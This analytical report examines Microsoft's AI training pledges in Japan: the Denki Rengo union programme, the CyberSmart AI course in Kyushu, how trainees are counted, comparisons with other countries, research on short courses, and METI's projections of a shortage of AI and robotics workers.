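Denki Rengo is a federation of company unions, so a Hitachi employee belongs to it through the union at Hitachi. In 2023 it had 574,000 members in 231 organisations, according to *産別政策ヒアリング調査 No.1*, the record of a talk given that year at 連合総研, a trade union research institute. These organisations included the group unions at Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC, as well as unions at Toshiba, Panasonic and Mitsubishi Electric. Microsoft's more recent figures are about 580,000 members and 180 affiliated unions.

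Muneaki Goto, head of the Japan Reskilling Initiative, introduced the union Denki Rengo to Microsoft's courses. A pilot began with a small group in October 2025, partly to let the organisers adjust the content. Microsoft then signed a memorandum of understanding with the union, a statement of intent that is usually not legally binding. By April 2026 the pilot was growing into a national programme. Microsoft did not say how many people had taken part in the pilot or when the courses would reach every affiliate.

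Yasuhiro Mizokami, a member of the union's central executive committee, was one of the first participants. In Microsoft's case study, he says he had tried AI out of curiosity but had never had a chance to use it in a way that helped him at work. He started by using it to summarise meeting notes. He now uses it to research policy questions, which requires comparing amended laws, government plans and many other documents, and he says he can get started much faster.

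Mizokami learned early on that AI's answers can be wrong. Before he writes anything, he asks the assistant for its sources, reads them and compares several points of view. He checks one answer at a time, unlike a developer testing an agent, so he needs no technical knowledge. Checking answers this way is probably the most useful habit a beginner's course can teach an office worker.

Mizokami is a union official who works with documents, and Microsoft chose to feature him in a publicity piece, so his experience is a poor guide to what a production-line member would get from the same course.

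Masashi Jimbo, the union's president, expects the training to protect jobs. He argues that people who learn to use AI do better work, which leads to better pay and conditions and in turn helps them keep their jobs. He adds that many industries are short of workers, so any time AI saves can go to more important tasks. In Microsoft's announcement, he said that AI literacy "is not a threat to employment". Knowing how to use AI seldom costs anyone a job, but it is harder to say whether AI itself will cost Denki Rengo's members theirs. Other Japanese unions and researchers are less confident than Jimbo.

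### Doubts among Japanese unions and researchers

Denki Rengo belongs to the Japan Council of Metalworkers' Unions, whose policy office is more cautious. 青井 (2025), in *金属労協のＡＩ政策*, accepted that Japan's labour shortage makes AI necessary, but warned that it could replace staff or help employers monitor them. The jobs most at risk involve a lot of clerical work and few important decisions, and many of the people who do them are women or non-regular workers, such as part-time and temporary staff. Japanese company unions have traditionally organised mainly regular employees, so courses offered through a union may miss some of those most at risk.

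For *職場における生成AIの活用による従業員への影響* (2026), Shinya Iwatsuki, a researcher at the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT), interviewed managers and union officials at two large companies that gave generative AI to all their staff. One was J, an information and communications company, and the other was K, a manufacturer. At both companies, AI helped employees write programs they could not have written alone, which supports the first step of Jimbo's argument. But AI also made basic programming skills less scarce, and Iwatsuki suggests that those skills may have lost some of their value.

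Iwatsuki found no change in jobs or pay at company J and could not tell whether either had changed at company K. This is mildly reassuring about jobs but does not support Jimbo's claim that better work leads to better pay. Both companies were early adopters whose unions favour AI, so workers elsewhere may fare differently.

One reason for the lack of pay rises may be that the gains are still small. 森川 (2025), in *人工知能・ロボット利用と生産性効果のダイナミクス*, surveyed people in Japan's machinery industry and found that 34 percent used AI at work, more than twice the share a year earlier. On average, users applied it to about 12 percent of their work and did that part about 20 percent more efficiently, a saving of roughly 2.4 percent, or about an hour in a forty-hour week. But people who kept using AI throughout the year applied it to more of their work and gained more from it, so Jimbo may just be early.

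The union at J was worried instead about a widening gap between employees who use AI well and those who do not. It asked the company to give everyone the same chance to learn. Management agreed to offer training to all employees but accepts that some will make better use of it than others. The union also pressed for faster training. J had planned for every employee to finish a basic digital and AI course by the end of 2025 and reached that goal in 2024. J's experience is a good argument for involving unions in training, and that argument doesn't depend on Jimbo's forecast.

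Factory workers may be harder to reach. K lets all its employees use its AI system, but those on the factory floor who do not normally work at a computer have difficulty using it directly. Denki Rengo will probably have the same problem, and Microsoft has not explained how it will teach these members.

JILPT surveyed about 22,000 workers in mid-2024 for *ＡＩの職場導入による働き方への影響等に関する調査（労働者Webアンケート）結果* (2025). Iwatsuki cites its finding that only about a quarter of companies using AI provided any training or financial support for learning about it. The share may well have risen since, but a free union course would still be valuable to someone whose employer offers nothing.

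A course does not give workers a say in how their employer uses AI. Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, argued in a May 2026 lecture on "worker-friendly" AI that people should decide how far to use the technology rather than rely on its developers' reasoning alone. Microsoft's framework agreement with Australia's national union confederation builds on an earlier memorandum about the rights and protections of Microsoft's own employees. The company has described its memorandum with Denki Rengo only as an agreement to provide training.

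### CyberSmart AI and the chip industry in Kyushu

Microsoft launched the CyberSmart AI course in March 2025, so only its expansion through Kyushu was new in April 2026. Participants study threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders that automatic alarms have missed. They also study hackers who work for foreign governments and how attackers and defenders use AI. The course supports the Japanese government's policy of "active cyber defence", which involves finding and stopping attackers before they do serious damage. It is free for government agencies, public organisations, companies and operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Microsoft has not published the course's length or how many people have taken it.

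Kyushu has become a centre of chip investment since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC decided to build there. The island's output of integrated circuits has grown by more than 60 percent since 2020, according to *事務局説明資料* (2026), a briefing from METI's regional bureau, 九州経済産業局. Between April 2021 and February 2026, companies announced 231 investment plans there worth about ¥5.8 trillion, more than three times what Microsoft plans to invest in the whole of Japan.

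The growth has created a need for staff. In March 2022, companies, universities, banks and public bodies founded the Kyushu Semiconductor Human Resource Development Consortium, which grew from 45 members to 166 in four years. Microsoft Japan joined on 4 March 2026, a month before Smith's visit to Tokyo, and takes part in both of the consortium's working groups.

One group works on recruitment and training. 九州半導体人材育成等コンソーシアム's *2025年度 人材育成WG活動 報告* (2026) lists surveys of staff shortages, guest lectures, training for teachers and meetings between students and companies. The other group tries to make the industry's supply chain more resilient and already holds cybersecurity seminars. CyberSmart AI seems to fit that group better, since an attack on one small supplier can hold up production at a much larger factory.

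Microsoft called itself the "first major international technology company" to join the consortium. That is hard to reconcile with 九州経済産業局's *事務局説明資料* (2025), which records that IBM Japan's Tokyo research laboratory joined in April 2025. The Japanese subsidiaries of two American companies, the chip equipment maker Lam Research and the chip design software company Synopsys, were also members before Microsoft. Microsoft's claim is true only if it excludes specialist chip companies and does not count the laboratory's membership as IBM's.

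Training and outreach activities by the consortium's members had drawn about 135,000 participants by the end of fiscal year 2024, and the consortium wants to reach 400,000 by March 2027 and 1.4 million by March 2032. These figures count attendances, so a student who goes to three events is counted three times. A workshop that Microsoft runs in Kyushu could count toward both the consortium's total and Microsoft's.

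Microsoft joined near the end of the consortium's first five-year phase, which runs until March 2027. The members plan to publish their programme for the second phase later that year. Kazutoshi Hokoya, a deputy director of the consortium's secretariat, described Microsoft's membership as a "starting point" for wider cooperation, so the details may still have been undecided in April 2026.

### Teachers and non-profit organisations

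Microsoft is bringing two global programmes to Japan, both at most a few months old at the time of the announcement. It introduced one of them, Elevate for Educators, in January 2026. The programme gives teachers free courses, a place to exchange ideas with colleagues in other countries, and a credential in classroom AI use, developed with the education association ISTE+ASCD. The credential was not yet available when Smith spoke in Tokyo. Microsoft listed its launch as May to July 2026 in a leaflet.

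Elevate for Changemakers is for non-profit organisations. In *Empowering the nonprofit sector to meet tomorrow’s challenges* (2026), which Microsoft published nine days before the Tokyo announcement, the company described three parts:

- A professional certificate in AI for non-profit work, which Microsoft developed with LinkedIn and NetHope, a group that helps charities use technology.
- Live and recorded lessons, from the basics of Copilot to rules for responsible use.
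- A fellowship for people whose organisations have an AI project ready to start, with expert guidance and other support.

The lessons cover ordinary office work, such as summarising meetings and writing up case notes. A charity worker would learn much the same skills as Mizokami, with examples from a different job.

Microsoft set no target for either programme in Japan. Globally, it wants more than 20 million people to earn AI credentials within two years through Microsoft Elevate, the wider initiative that includes both programmes. Microsoft gave the teachers' programme its own national launch in Korea, which it described in *In the Age of AI, Focusing More on the Essence of Education*. For Japan, the April announcement covered teachers and non-profit organisations in one sentence.

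### Research grants and a fellowship

The $1 million grant programme mainly pays for computing. Microsoft argued that Japan has valuable scientific data in fields such as medicine and materials, but that many researchers lack the computers to analyse it on a large scale. Microsoft did not say how many grants it would award or when applications would open. The money would support 50 projects at $20,000 each.

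The fellowship has more to do with training, since it will give future research leaders practical experience with AI and contacts among scientists abroad. Microsoft also promised broader AI courses for researchers, again without numbers or dates. Kohei Itoh, the president of Keio University, which has worked with Microsoft for years, hopes the effort will extend to the humanities and social sciences. A historian would benefit from a course on searching archives with AI, but it would not make them an engineer.

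### Who could count towards the million

The answer depends on whether the target includes "workers" in strategically important industries or only engineers and developers.

| Group | If "workers" count | If only engineers and developers count | Number published for Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denki Rengo members | Yes | Only members in technical jobs | About 580,000 with access |
| CyberSmart AI participants in Kyushu | Yes, if they work in the chip industry | Security engineers, but not office staff | None |
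| Researchers | Depends on their field | Perhaps those who write software | None |
| Teachers and non-profit staff | Probably not | No | None |

Microsoft's wording suggests that the broader total includes union members. It described their industry as "one of Japan's most strategically important sectors", almost the same phrase it used for the one million. It introduced the support for teachers and non-profit organisations with the words "Beyond the workforce", which suggests that the total excludes them.

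On that reading, union members who take introductory courses could make up as much as 58 percent of the million. If Microsoft counts them separately, the combined maximum of 1.58 million is almost certainly too high, because some members at Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC will probably also train through their employers. If 100,000 did, for example, the maximum would fall to 1.48 million.

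## When a person counts as trained

Totals such as 1.48 or 1.58 million also depend on what people have to do before Microsoft counts them. Microsoft could count a union member when the course becomes available, when they finish it, or at some point in between. It has not said which point it will use for the engineer programme, and the choice could make the total several times larger or smaller.

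### From an invitation to a skill

Suppose a company offers a GitHub Copilot course to 1,000 engineers. The numbers below are hypothetical, but training programmes often lose people in roughly this way.

| Stage | What the engineer has done | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Offered access | Nothing yet, apart from receiving a link | 1,000 |
| Enrolled | Signed up | 600 |
| Finished a lesson | Worked through one part of the course | 450 |
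| Completed the course | Worked through every part | 250 |
| Earned a credential | Passed an exam | 80 |
| Used the skill at work | Applied it to a real project within six months | 150 |

The company could truthfully announce either that it had given 1,000 engineers the opportunity to learn or that 80 had earned a credential. If it announced only that it had "trained its engineers", outsiders couldn't tell which group it meant.

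Engineers can use a tool like Copilot without passing an exam, so more of them use the skill than pass. Some of the 150 may not have finished the course. An engineer who learns enough from two lessons and goes back to work has arguably done better than one who sits through all ten and never opens Copilot again, but a count of completed courses would include only the second engineer.

Completing a course can mean very little, since some online courses mark a lesson as finished once the learner has clicked to the last page. Credentials are usually better evidence of training, but they range from a badge for attending a workshop to a pass in a supervised two-hour exam.

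Employers care most about use at work, which is the hardest stage to measure. GitHub can record how often an engineer accepts Copilot's suggestions. But an engineer who had used Copilot for two years before the course would look the same in those records as one who learned to use it in the course.

### Three million people in sixteen months

The 2024 pledge is the best available guide to how Microsoft counts people in Japan, because the company has already reported the result. The announcement was loosely worded, promising AI training for more than three million "people" in one passage and for three million "full-time and part-time workers" in another. It also included students and vocational high schools, and many of those pupils would not have been workers.

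In March 2025, Microsoft described the three million people as "including individuals, developers, and organizations of all sizes". It presumably meant the organisations' employees, but the loose wording suggests that it had no strict rule for counting people.

The training also varied widely. Developers could attend workshops, small businesses could go to seminars and consultation sessions, and local governments could get programmes adapted to their legal and technical requirements. Managers could take a course on LinkedIn, and Microsoft planned a "micro degree" with the United Nations University that would teach the basics of AI in less than ten hours. Microsoft has not said how many of the three million took each kind of training, or whether attending one seminar was enough to count as trained.

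Microsoft's count of people trained passed three million in 16 months, which would be around August 2025, about 20 months before the deadline. By April 2026 the total was more than 3.4 million, or about one in twenty workers in Japan. That number is believable if the training consisted of short lessons, but it would be remarkable for anything longer.

Microsoft described this result differently in English and Japanese. In the English version of its case study of Denki Rengo, it wrote that it had "helped skill 3.4 million people in AI". In the Japanese version, in the same file, it wrote that it had given 3.4 million people opportunities to learn about AI. Such an opportunity could be just the link in the table's top row.

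Miki Tsusaka, the president of Microsoft Japan, used wording between the two in a New Year's message, *日本マイクロソフト 2026 年社長年頭挨拶* (2026). Tsusaka wrote in Japanese that the company had met its goal of providing reskilling to three million people, while the English version again had "helping to skill". Providing reskilling suggests an actual course, but it does not mean that anyone finished one.

"Providing opportunities" is a stock phrase in Japanese corporate writing, and whoever chose it may not have been thinking about definitions. But if all 3.4 million people had completed a course, Microsoft would have had a good reason to say so, and it has not done so in either language. The cautious reading is that 3.4 million people took part in, or at least received access to, some kind of training, and that an unknown number finished it.

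Microsoft has published no counting rule, breakdown by course or outside audit that would show when a person counts as trained. It has no obvious duty to, since the pledge was voluntary. But the missing information matters more now than it did in 2024, because Microsoft presents the earlier result as an achievement that its new programmes build on.

### Why the monthly pace says little

Three million people in 16 months is an average of 187,500 a month. Microsoft needs to train about 17,500 engineers and developers a month to reach one million by the end of 2030. At the earlier pace, it would reach one million in under six months.

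The comparison means little unless both programmes require about the same amount of training per person. If the average learner under the 2024 pledge spent one hour on a lesson, Microsoft and its partners would have provided 187,500 hours of learning a month. The new programme would have to provide 490,000 hours a month, more than two and a half times as much, if every engineer took a four-day course of 28 hours, but only 17,500 if every engineer took a one-hour lesson instead.

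The two workloads are equal when an engineer's training lasts a little under 11 times as long as the earlier learner's. In this example, a ten-hour online course on GitHub Copilot would be nearly long enough. So the engineer programme could be much easier or much harder than the 2024 pledge, and the headline numbers aren't enough to tell which.

The earlier pace also seems to have dropped. If Microsoft reached three million around August 2025 and 3.4 million in April 2026, it added about 400,000 people in eight months, or 50,000 a month. Microsoft may have promoted its courses less once it had met the target. It may also have calculated the 3.4 million some time before April, in which case the drop was smaller. Either way, 187,500 a month is a poor guide to what Microsoft can keep up for nearly five years, particularly when it can no longer count anyone who wants to learn about AI.

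### One engineer, three records

A Fujitsu engineer might take a short AI course at home in 2025, using a private email address. In 2027 Fujitsu might enrol the engineer in a Foundry course under a work address, and a few months later the engineer might take an introductory course through the union. Microsoft would then have three records and could easily count three people.

It would be reasonable to count an engineer who qualifies under both pledges once under each. It would be a mistake to add 3.4 million and one million and say that Microsoft had trained 4.4 million people in Japan, because that total would count the engineer twice.

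Counting the same engineer twice within the engineer programme would be more serious. If Microsoft counted one million completed courses and the average trainee had taken 1.25, it would have trained 800,000 people. The more engineers Microsoft persuaded to take another course, the more the count would overstate the number of people trained.

Avoiding double counting requires a way to recognise a person across courses, such as a Microsoft account or an employee number. This is fairly simple when everyone studies on Microsoft's website, but harder when Hitachi teaches a class itself and sends Microsoft only the total. Sending names would raise privacy questions, but Hitachi could give each trainee a single code to use for every course. A subcontractor's programmer who trained with both Hitachi and NEC would still have two codes unless the companies agreed on a common system.

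Microsoft's figures for Saudi Arabia show how much programmes can overlap. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had engaged more than one million people there in AI, cloud and data programmes over the past few years. It also reported over one million enrolments at a single AI academy, and over one million learners in a national scheme for which it supplied more than two-thirds of the curriculum. The last two figures add up to at least two million. Either many people took part in both programmes or enrolled more than once, or Microsoft left some of them out of its overall total. All of these are legitimate, but adding the figures together would give the wrong number of people.

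### What Microsoft counts in other countries

Microsoft has been more precise about its training in Brazil. In its *Brazil Impact Report 2023/2024*, Microsoft (2024) stated that its courses reached more than 12.7 million people between July 2020 and June 2024, and that more than 2.8 million of them, or about 22 percent, completed at least one.

Elsewhere in the Brazilian report, Microsoft describes the same 2.8 million people as "skilled", so in Brazil the term meant finishing at least one course. If Microsoft used that definition in Japan, the 3.4 million would be a much stronger result than the Japanese wording suggests. If it counted opportunities, the figure would be more comparable to Brazil's 12.7 million than to its 2.8 million. The Brazilian report doesn't establish which measure Microsoft used in Japan, but it shows that Microsoft can report the two numbers separately.

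Taking 22 percent of Japan's 3.4 million would not give a useful estimate. If the 3.4 million had already finished a course, the calculation would wrongly exclude most of them. Completion rates also differ greatly from country to country. In Saudi Arabia, Microsoft reported that over 800,000 of the more than one million people it had engaged completed their training, or roughly 80 percent. Some of the difference may come from the courses and some from the wording, because "reached" could include people who only looked at a web page, while "engaged" seems to mean they took part in something.

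Microsoft's largest training figures are for India. According to People Matters' *Microsoft to invest $3 billion in India*, Microsoft set out in 2024 to train two million people by 2025 and trained 2.4 million in under a year. It then promised to train ten million by 2030. After training 5.6 million in 2025, it doubled the target to 20 million that December.

One of the courses in India is far more demanding than anything Microsoft has described for Japan. Microsoft's *Micro-degree, macro impact* describes a one-year programme at government training institutes that includes 1,600 hours of Python, data science, generative AI and other subjects. Just over 350 of the 5.6 million people trained had taken it. Microsoft calls it a "micro-degree", almost the same name as the course in Japan that takes under ten hours.

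In Australia, Microsoft has mixed several stages in one announcement. Less than three weeks after Smith's visit to Tokyo, Microsoft (2026) promised to help three million Australians build AI skills by the end of 2028. As evidence of progress, it cited 500,000 enrolments at a training institute, 150,000 employees "trained" in the past year with large employers, and 5,328 students "reached" by a coding organisation. Each number may be accurate, but adding them together would not give the number of people trained.

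Microsoft has met national training targets ahead of schedule in India and Japan, and did so with two earlier pledges in Australia. It took the Australian results as a sign of strong demand, which is probably part of the explanation, since free courses on a fashionable subject attract people. But Microsoft also chooses both the target and the counting method, and can count anyone from a schoolchild to a software architect, which makes the targets easier to meet.

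Microsoft tripled its pledge in Australia and doubled it in India, but in Japan it went from three million people to one million. The smaller number fits a programme for a narrower group, and perhaps one that will require more of each person. This is a mild reason to think that Microsoft does not intend to repeat the 2024 pledge under a new name.

In July 2025, Microsoft set a worldwide goal of 20 million people earning AI credentials, a stricter measure than training (Microsoft, 2025). *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (Smith and Crampton, February 2026) gave the deadline as 2028. Each credential has a recipient and a date, so an auditor could check a sample of them. The Japan pledge is only to "train" one million people, so Microsoft can count people who never earn a credential.

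### Do short courses make a difference?

Even an accurate count of completed courses would not measure whether they had made anyone better at their job. Microsoft has published some figures on what happened to people after training, including more than 236,000 newly employed in Brazil. According to Entrepreneur, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, credited the training programmes in India with helping over 125,000 people find jobs or entrepreneurial opportunities. That is about 2 percent of the 5.6 million trained there.

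The low percentage doesn't necessarily mean the training failed, because many trainees already had jobs or were still studying. The bigger problem is that some of the 125,000 would have found work anyway. The same applies to the long Indian course. At one institute, almost 90 percent of students found jobs through campus recruitment, but the programme attracts ambitious people. One graduate whom Microsoft featured already had a postgraduate qualification in computer systems.

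A fair test needs a similar group of people who did not get the training. Researchers have run few such tests of short AI courses, but several studies address parts of the question.

In *The Value of Non-traditional Credentials in the Labor Market* (2024), Susan Athey and Emil Palikot describe an experiment with more than 800,000 people who had finished technology or business courses on the website Coursera. They encouraged a randomly chosen group to display their course certificates on LinkedIn and made it easier to do so. A year later, they checked about 40,000 profiles and found that people in the encouraged group were 6 percent more likely to report a new job.

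Everyone in the experiment had finished a course, so the difference came from showing the certificate rather than from learning the material. Most participants lived in developing countries and had no university degree. NEC already knows what its experienced engineers can do, so they would probably gain less from a certificate.

The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, and linked their answers to official employment records. Many employers had encouraged staff to use AI chatbots, often with training, and 83 percent of their workers used the tools, compared with 47 percent of workers whose employers had not. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, close to the 2.4 percent that Morikawa's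 survey of Japan's machinery industry implies.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2 percent. This suggests that employers can get people to use AI without changing their pay, at least at first. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the tools could do much less than they can now. They also measured encouragement in general, so they cannot show what a four-day course on building agents would do for a programmer.

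Learning with an AI assistant may also be less effective than it feels. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar Python library by completing short programming tasks. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The AI users were about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

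The experiment is a useful warning about hands-on exercises in the engineer programme, because a trainee can hand in working code that Copilot wrote and understand little of it. It doesn't rule out teaching Copilot, since some participants asked the assistant to explain its code or the underlying ideas, and they learned more than those who just had it do the work. A good instructor could teach that habit. The study was small and covered a single session, so it cannot show what people would remember after months of practice.

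Trainees' own opinions are an unreliable measure of whether a course helped. Joel Becker and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation METR, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks and randomly chose which ones could be done with AI. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is no guide to today's Copilot. But that the programmers misjudged their own speed is still a good reason not to judge a course by a satisfaction survey.

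Microsoft and the five companies could run a better test at little extra cost. They cannot train everyone at once, so they could randomly choose which applicants start in spring and which in autumn. Over the summer, they could give both groups the same programming tasks and compare the speed and quality of their work. A few thousand engineers would be enough to detect a fairly small improvement, and the autumn group would only have to wait a few months for training.

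### Progress since April 2026

No figure for how many people the engineer programme has trained has come to light since the announcement. On 3 August 2026, Tsusaka presented Microsoft Japan's strategy for its 2027 financial year and said the spread of AI in Japan was accelerating even by world standards. クラウド Watch summed up the presentation in its headline as a plan to change business processes and improve security.

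The lack of a figure is weak evidence of a slow start. In March 2025, eleven months after announcing its 2024 pledge, Microsoft gave an update that described courses and seminars but included no running total. The company says it passed three million about five months later.

To reach one million people by the end of 2030 at a steady pace, the engineer programme would need to train about 17,500 a month, or about 140,000 by early December 2026. A much lower total by then would not necessarily mean the programme was in trouble, because the five companies may need time to choose courses, find instructors and decide whom to enrol. But if nobody started until April 2027, the programme would have to train about 22,000 people a month to meet its target.

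## The shortage the training is meant to address

Even if Microsoft trains a million people on time, Japan may be just as short of engineers as before. Microsoft presented the training as a response to METI's projection that the country will lack 3.26 million AI and robotics workers in 2040. To get this number, METI described the economy it hopes Japan will have in 2040, worked out how many people that economy would need in each occupation, and subtracted the number Japan would have if recent trends continued.

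### How METI arrived at 3.26 million

METI, working with the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a government research body, first assumed that investment in Japan would grow by about 4 percent a year and reach ¥200 trillion in 2040, a target the government shares with business. Japan's GDP would then rise from ¥547 trillion in 2021 to ¥975 trillion, before adjusting for inflation. If investment grew by only 0.7 percent a year, GDP would reach ¥607 trillion. Yoji Muto, then METI's minister, set out both cases in *2040年の産業構造・就業構造推計について* (2025), but gave the shortage of workers only for the faster-growing economy.

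METI's *「2040年に向けたシナリオ」の定量化と2040年の就業構造推計について* (2025) estimates demand by taking the number of people each industry would employ in the growing economy and dividing them among occupations in the same proportions as in 2020. For example, if mechanical engineers made up 3 percent of an industry's workers in 2020, and the industry would have a million workers in 2040, METI would start with 30,000 mechanical engineers. METI then adjusted the result for the work that AI and robots would take over.

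METI based its supply estimate on a forecast that about 63 million people would be working in 2040. It assumed that each occupation would keep growing or shrinking within each industry as it had in recent years. This assumption leaves out the usual effects of a shortage, such as higher pay drawing people in from other jobs.

METI calculated that Japan would need 4.98 million AI and robotics workers but have only 1.72 million, a gap of 3.26 million. Japan had 1.96 million such workers in 2021, so METI expected their number to fall by 12 percent while the need grew to about two and a half times the 2021 workforce. It called the gap a risk if present trends continued. METI measured the gap against an ambitious plan, and Japan would probably need fewer of these workers if it missed the investment target.

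### The 2026 revision

METI had revised its projection by 3 February 2026, two months before Microsoft cited the older one. The education ministry, MEXT, included the main revised figures in a document of that date (MEXT, 2026). METI explained its changes to the method in *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026).

| AI and robotics workers | First version (2025) | Revised version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
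| Working at the start | 1.96 million (2021) | 2.36 million (2022) |
| Needed in 2040 | 4.98 million | 7.82 million |
| Available in 2040 | 1.72 million | 4.43 million |
| Gap | 3.26 million | 3.39 million |

The revision widened the gap by only 4 percent, so Microsoft's use of the older figure makes little difference. But the projected need rose by 57 percent, and the projected supply became more than two and a half times as large. The group shrinks by 2040 in the first version but nearly doubles in the revised one.

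These changes happened to nearly cancel out. If METI had revised only the supply, the gap would have fallen to 550,000, while revising only the need would have raised it to 6.1 million. Because the two projections reach a similar gap from such different estimates of supply and need, their agreement is weaker support for that figure than it first appears.

Part of the explanation is probably that METI's revised version let each industry's mix of occupations follow past trends instead of fixing it at its 2020 level. This would raise the need for occupations that have been growing. METI also switched to a different official survey, examined AI's effect on each occupation more closely and took account of each region's population trends. It did not publish how much each change contributed.

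### Whom METI counted

METI described AI and robotics workers as mechanical engineers, "other" information-processing and communications engineers, and people in similar occupations, but gave no complete list. The word "other" could matter a great deal because Japanese statistics have separate categories for system designers and for people who write software. Read literally, METI's description mentions neither group, although they are the people Microsoft most obviously wants to train.

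METI probably did include them. It projects that information and communications companies alone will have 1.02 million more AI and robotics workers than they need in 2040. A surplus that large would be hard to get from a leftover category, since Japan had about 1.25 million IT engineers of every kind in 2020.

The group is much wider than AI specialists. In *ＩＴ人材需給に関する調査（概要）* (2019), METI separately estimated a 2030 shortage of between 12,000 and 124,000 people who research AI models, develop software that contains AI, or plan and sell AI products. Most of the 3.39 million would be people who use AI and robots in other businesses.

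### Too many clerks, too few engineers

METI expects the problem to be that people have the wrong occupations, rather than a large overall shortage of workers. It projects that the number of people at work will fall from about 67 million in 2022 to 63 million in 2040, but that AI, robots and better skills will make up for the equivalent of about two million workers.

Japan would have 14.76 million clerical workers but need only 10.39 million, a surplus of 4.37 million. It would be short of 2.6 million people in factories, construction, services and other frontline work. METI expects a shortage of 1.81 million professionals in total, so there must be a combined surplus of about 1.58 million professionals outside the AI and robotics group.

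Other forecasters are less sure that the overall supply of workers will match demand. Sachi Matsuoka and Satomi Hayakawa (2026), in *人的資本経営に求められる労働需給将来推計*, reported that the Nomura Research Institute expects Japan to be short of about 11 million workers in 2040. The Mitsubishi Research Institute estimated in 2023 that the country would be short of 1.9 million in 2035, according to *社会が求める理工系人材とは誰か* (2026). This estimate already subtracts 9.7 million jobs that the institute expected generative AI and other digital technology to make unnecessary. If that number is even modestly too low, the shortage could become a surplus.

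### Where the figure of 790,000 comes from

Microsoft's case study of Denki Rengo gives a different figure for the shortage, of up to 790,000 technology professionals by 2030. That figure dates from June 2016, when METI's *IT人材の最新動向と将来推計に関する調査結果* projected a shortage of 410,000, 590,000 or 790,000 for 2030, depending on how fast the IT market grew. METI emphasised the middle projection. The highest required the market to grow by 2 to 4 percent a year.

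METI also expected the number of IT workers to peak at 923,000 in 2019 and then fall to 857,000 by 2030, because Japan would have fewer young people. The forecast soon proved too pessimistic. The 2015 census found 994,000 IT workers, about 75,000 more than METI had estimated for that year, and a growing share of graduates were choosing the field.

*IT人材需給に関する調査* (Mizuho Information & Research Institute, 2019) updated the consultancy's earlier projection for METI. It projected 1.13 million IT workers in 2030 and a shortage of 449,000 in its middle scenario. The shortage in the high scenario was still 787,000, but only because the report raised that scenario's market growth to between 3 and 9 percent a year. Those rates came from a survey in which companies predicted their own needs.

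Microsoft could have taken its figure from either report, since 787,000 rounds to 790,000. The figure is the top of the range in both. "Up to" is accurate, but a reader would not guess that the same researchers also calculated a shortage of 164,000 and, with low market growth and faster gains in productivity, a surplus of 72,000.

The supply forecast is also out of date. The 2020 census counted roughly 1.25 million IT engineers, already more than the consultancy expected in 2030. The categories may not match exactly, and demand has also grown since 2019, so this does not prove that the shortage has gone, but it does make the 790,000 figure a poor guide to 2030. Adding that figure to the 3.26 million would count many of the same engineers twice.

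### Would the training reach the industries with the gap?

Microsoft wrote that its training "responds to" the METI projection, without explaining how one would affect the other. For the training to ease the shortage, Japan must really be going to lack these workers, the training must add to their number, and the people trained must work where the gap is. The shortage is plausible if Japan comes close to METI's investment target. The location of the trainees is harder to defend, because METI's revised projection also shows which industries would be short:

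| Industry | AI and robotics workers in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 1.25 million too few |
| Wholesale and retail | 770,000 too few |
| Construction | 260,000 too few |
| Transport and postal services | 260,000 too few |
| Hotels and restaurants | 210,000 too few |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 70,000 too few |
| Information and communications | 1.02 million too many |
| All other industries (calculated from the total) | 1.59 million too few |
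| **Total** | **3.39 million too few** |

NTT Data and SoftBank are in information and communications, the only industry in METI's table with a surplus. Most of Fujitsu's and NEC's work for clients probably belongs there too. Hitachi fits the projection best because it also employs engineers in factories.

METI's surplus of 1.02 million means that, if people keep joining IT companies at the recent rate, those companies will have more engineers than the growth scenario requires, while factories and shops will have too few. It is not a forecast that a million programmers will be unemployed.

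The best defence of Microsoft's choice of partners is that system integrators do much of their work for other industries. Mizuho Bank (2025) reported that IT companies still employed 73.6 percent of Japan's IT workers in 2020. A Fujitsu engineer might spend a year installing an inspection system in a car factory. METI classifies workers by their employer's industry, so it would count this engineer under information and communications even though the factory benefits. If manufacturers keep buying software from IT companies, engineers counted under information and communications will fill some of the manufacturers' projected shortage.

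This is a good answer to the objection about location, but it does not reduce the total. METI reached 3.39 million by subtracting the IT companies' surplus of 1.02 million people from the other industries' shortage of 4.41 million. Even if every surplus engineer at an IT company worked full time for a factory or a shop, the country would still lack 3.39 million.

The system integrators' engineers could not cover the whole shortage either. A programmer who knows Foundry can help a factory's robots recognise faulty parts, but probably couldn't design the arm that picks them up. METI's group includes mechanical engineers, so part of the manufacturing shortage is in skills that training on Microsoft's five products would not teach.

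### Does retraining an engineer add a worker?

The training could increase the number of engineers only if it reaches people who are not engineers already. A Fujitsu programmer who takes a course on GitHub Copilot, for example, would not add to the total.

METI's 2019 study shows the difficulty clearly. METI divided IT workers into conventional ones, who build and maintain ordinary systems for clients, and advanced ones, who work with AI and connected devices. It then calculated the shortage in 2030 for different rates of retraining from conventional to advanced work:

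| Conventional workers retrained each year | Conventional workers | Advanced workers | Total shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100,000 too many | 550,000 too few | 450,000 |
| 2 percent | In balance | 450,000 too few | 450,000 |
| About 2 to 6 percent | 180,000 too few | 270,000 too few | 450,000 |

Faster retraining halves the shortage of advanced workers, which may be very valuable, but the total shortage stays the same. At the fastest rate of retraining, Japan begins to run short of people to maintain its older systems, which banks and government agencies would quickly notice.

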